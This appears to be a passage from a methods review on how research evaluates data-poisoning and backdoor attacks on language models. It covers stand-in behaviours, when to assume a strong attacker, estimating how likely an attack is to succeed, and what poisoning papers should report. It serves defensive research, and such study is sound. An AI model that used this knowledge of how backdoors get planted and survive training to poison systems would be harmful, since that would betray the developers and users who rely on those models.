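Researchers often test a harmless stand-in, such as gibberish, for the behaviour they worry about. Gibberish is easy to learn and safety training does not specifically discourage it, so these tests probably overstate how well an attack would work. A stand-in that is harder to teach than the real behaviour can understate it. In the voting experiments by Hillel and colleagues, a false fact about an invented animal spread much less than insecure code did. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve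 and to Evaluate*, argue that security problems are less clearly defined for language models than for older systems, which makes it harder to choose a good stand-in.

### When to assume a strong attacker

Security researchers have good reason to assume an attacker who knows everything, because a developer can't be sure that the training method will stay secret, and attackers can study a defence after its release. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences against altered test inputs, all accepted at a leading conference, and got around seven. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) warn that research on language models may repeat this history, in which poor evaluation made many weak defences look effective.

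The strongest attacker a given budget allows is the right standard for judging a defence, because a defence that stops this attacker also stops weaker ones with the same budget. Sosnin and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model's weights at every training step and can change goals during training. A limit on the damage this attacker can do also applies to an outsider with the same budget who knows nothing about the weights.

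The same assumption is wrong for estimating how likely an attack is to succeed. A rough estimate has to multiply several probabilities:

> chance of a successful attack = P(someone tries) × P(enough poison gets in) × P(the backdoor survives later training) × P(it works when triggered)

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose an attack works 95% of the time in a laboratory where the researchers insert the poison and stop after pretraining. If a real attacker has a 20% chance of getting enough poison into the data, and the backdoor has a 30% chance of surviving post-training, the chance of success is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.95, or about 6%, even if someone is certain to try. These numbers are invented, and for most real systems the chances that someone tries, that enough poison gets in, and that the backdoor survives are unknown.

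Developers should test a defence against a strong attacker, but whether to pay for it depends on which attacks are likely and how much harm they would do. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers may study attackers with perfect knowledge, and that companies may reasonably prioritise more common threats. However, a lack of known incidents is weak evidence of safety when few companies can detect poisoning.

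Average success rates also hide differences between targets. An attack that succeeds on 26% of random targets may have a 26% chance on each one, or it may always work on about a quarter of them and never on the rest. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, recommend testing attacks on the targets that are hardest to poison, and propose ways to find the hardest and easiest targets using only a clean model. The hardest targets matter when an attacker has one particular goal. An attacker satisfied with any mistake can pick the easiest target, so the average understates the risk from that kind of attacker.

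### What a poisoning paper should report

Some recent work describes more clearly what an attack requires. *FRAME* (2025), a method for assessing risks to machine-learning systems, lists separately whether an attack requires changing training examples, changing labels, knowing the victim's data, or inserting a trigger digitally or physically. But *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) leaves partial knowledge, limited control of the training pipeline and data validation for future work.

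The problems above suggest that a paper should report:

- Who the attacker could be, which parts of an example they can write, and what they know about the data, model and training settings. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend replacing "white-box" and "black-box" with perfect, limited or zero knowledge of each named component.
- The poison count and its share of the whole dataset, of the relevant class or subject, and, for text, of the tokens. The paper should also say how often training repeats each poisoned example.
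- Results for at least two dataset sizes with the same poison count, and the largest budget that failed as well as the smallest that worked.
- The same test on an unpoisoned model, and results for an architecture that the attacker did not use.
- The number of targets and training runs, with the spread of results. The standard error of a success rate p over N independent trials is √(p(1 − p)/N), so a 60% success rate over 30 trials is uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way, and a 95% range is twice as wide.
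- Whether the poison went in before or after curation, how much survived, and how well the attack worked after each later stage of training.
- The money, computing time and human work the attack would take, including any accounts, domains or moderation checks that the experiment skipped.
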